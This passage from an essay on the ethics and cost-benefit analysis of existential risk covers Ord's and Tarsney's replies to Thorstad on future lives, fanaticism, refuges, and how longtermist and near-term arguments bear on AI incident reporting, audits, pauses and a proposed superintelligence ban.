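Ord replied to Thorstad in an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*. He argues that Bostrom's calculation needs only a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk eventually falls to a very low level for reasons other than today's precaution, so the precaution itself doesn't have to make the next billion years safe. Such a low level of risk is possible, since the nautilus and its relatives have survived for about 500 million years.

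However, a one-in-a-million chance would reduce Bostrom's 10^16 expected lives to 10^10, roughly the number of people alive now. The stakes stay astronomical only if the chance is much higher, as Ord believes it is. He accepts that if the risk stays high, the value of preventing extinction falls from "overwhelming" to "just 'large'", approaching its value for people already alive.

Ord agrees with Thorstad that the more dangerous someone thinks the distant future will be, the less reason they have to save humanity for the sake of that future. Higher risk in the next decade, by contrast, strengthens the near-term case because there are more deaths to prevent. The longtermist argument therefore depends on risk being high now and very low later. Ord suggests a constitution for humanity that would limit each generation to a shrinking share of a fixed risk budget, but no government today can bind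 its successors for a thousand years.

Ord thinks that a possible collapse in birth rates wouldn't change the average number of future lives much. If there is a 99% chance of 30 billion future lives and a 1% chance of 10^14, the average is still about 10^12. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) makes a similar reply in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, using a possible future of 10^52 lives. Thorstad's corrections could remove many zeros from that number and still leave it enormous.

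### Minute chances of enormous payoffs

In these replies, the average stays high because of unlikely futures with immense populations. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has examined how much the case for longtermism depends on such futures.

Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Global health programmes would buy about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent extinction would raise the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years by at least 2 in 100 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic guess. If humanity later spreads through space at a tenth of light speed, the extinction work does more good as long as the yearly chance of a later event that cancels its effect, such as another extinction threat, is below about 1 in 7,400. If humanity never leaves the solar system, that chance must be below about 1 in 80 million.

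Nobody knows which future will happen, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities. Suppose there is only a 1-in-1,000 chance that humanity will settle space and, if it does, a 1-in-1,000 chance that the yearly risk will be one in a million or less. The work on extinction is then about 47 times as valuable as the health programmes. But nearly all of that value depends on both conditions holding and the money making the difference to humanity's survival, which has a probability of about 2 in 10^20.

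Many people doubt that anyone should give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of a larger one, no matter how much larger. Philosophers call the willingness to make that trade fanaticism. Tarsney concludes that the case for longtermism is robust for people who always maximise expected value, but may be unacceptable to those who don't.

Longtermists reply that there is no agreed rule for ignoring small probabilities, and that any cut-off would be arbitrary. They also argue that Tarsney's pessimistic guess may be far too low. One published estimate implies that $1 million could cut the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million, which is five million times Tarsney's guess. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism* prefers Tarsney's approach to Thorstad's because it allows for uncertainty about how dangerous the far future will be.

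The near-term case for AI laws also relies on small probabilities, such as incident reporting's 1-in-1.2-million reduction in risk. But it doesn't depend on a chain of guesses about space travel, and the possible loss has an upper limit. Car-safety regulators work with similar odds for each driver, though they can check their estimates against thousands of crashes a year.

### Where the two arguments part

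In the wide test's middle case, the near-term argument and the argument from future lives support the same decision on incident reporting, published testing and audits. The argument from future lives can't make testing and audits pass the narrow test, because that test excludes unprecedented disasters, and extinction would be one.

The longtermist and cost-benefit arguments could still lead to different versions of the same duty. Shulman and Thornley use estimates that imply only about one in 50 full-scale nuclear wars would permanently destroy humanity's potential, so longtermists give nuclear risk a lower priority than it would get under a cost-benefit test. Similarly, someone concerned only with extinction would want AI auditors to concentrate on loss of control and engineered pandemics, while an official applying the cost-benefit test would want them to look for weaknesses that help ordinary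 hackers.

The arguments differ more over measures that would do great harm in the near term. If a ten-year pause in AI development delayed treatments that would have prevented 1% of the world's deaths, about six million people would die. Leaving aside any other harm, the pause would save lives on balance among people now alive only if it cut the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 1,300. On Bostrom's count of future lives, a cut of 1 in 1.7 billion would be enough. With 30 billion future lives, the cut would have to be about 1 in 6,300, so the gap between the arguments depends mainly on the population estimates that Thorstad disputes.

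Bostrom has reached very different conclusions depending on whom he counts. In 2003 he argued that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because such a delay is a tiny part of humanity's possible future. His 2026 calculation, which covers only people now alive, often supports no more than a brief pause.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026). Under a near-term test, every year of lost medical and economic progress would count against the bill, so it would need a large and fairly certain cut in risk to pass that test.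 The argument from future lives makes those losses almost irrelevant if the ban lowers the risk of extinction, but it doesn't clearly support a permanent ban. If superintelligence could one day be safe and would make the future much larger or better, a permanent ban might destroy much of the potential that longtermists want to protect.

Refuges are the clearest case of a benefit that goes mainly to future generations. Suppose a refuge for 10,000 people costs $1.65 billion a year, and there is a 0.018% yearly chance of a catastrophe in which all of them would otherwise die. The refuge saves 1.8 lives a year in expectation, worth about $26 million, or less than 2% of its cost. But if its occupants could rebuild civilisation, a longtermist might think it one of the best purchases a government could make.

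### Whether advocates should leave out future generations

Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to argue openly for their views, and to ask governments only for what citizens are then willing to pay for. A cost-benefit test can include this willingness to pay, because such tests measure the preferences of people now alive. The US Justice Department did something similar when it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would each pay $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects, which is 26 times the middle estimate of the cost of complying with all four AI duties.

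Public opinion on extinction seems easy to shift. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills almost everyone. The share rose to 50% when researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked them to assume that future life would be much better than life today. But agreeing with a survey question is much easier than paying a tax, so these answers may not show that people would pay to reduce the risk of extinction.

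Ord objects that cost-benefit arguments persuade civil servants but bore or repel many voters and politicians. He also thinks it can be right for leaders to get ahead of public opinion, as some did in ending slavery. Shulman and Thornley reply that their cost-benefit test limits which policies longtermists should ask for, and that advocates can still defend those policies with other arguments. They also think it would be both wrong and impractical for a government to go far beyond what its citizens are willing to give.

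An advocate of incident reporting or audits loses little by arguing from the interests of people now alive. Adding the argument from astronomical stakes would bring in disputes about population ethics and space travel, and it would make opponents suspect that a modest reporting rule is the first step towards an unlimited programme. Officials also need a test that some proposals can fail, and on Bostrom's numbers almost any measure that reduces the risk of extinction at all would pass.

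Without the argument from astronomical stakes, refuges would get almost no money, and governments might stop at precautions that protect the present generation at low cost, even if much of the risk to humanity remained. Leaving the argument out could also mislead the public about what would change an advocate's mind. If new evidence showed that audits prevent half as much harm as expected, an advocate who supports them for the sake of people now alive might drop them, but one thinking of 10^16 future lives would not.
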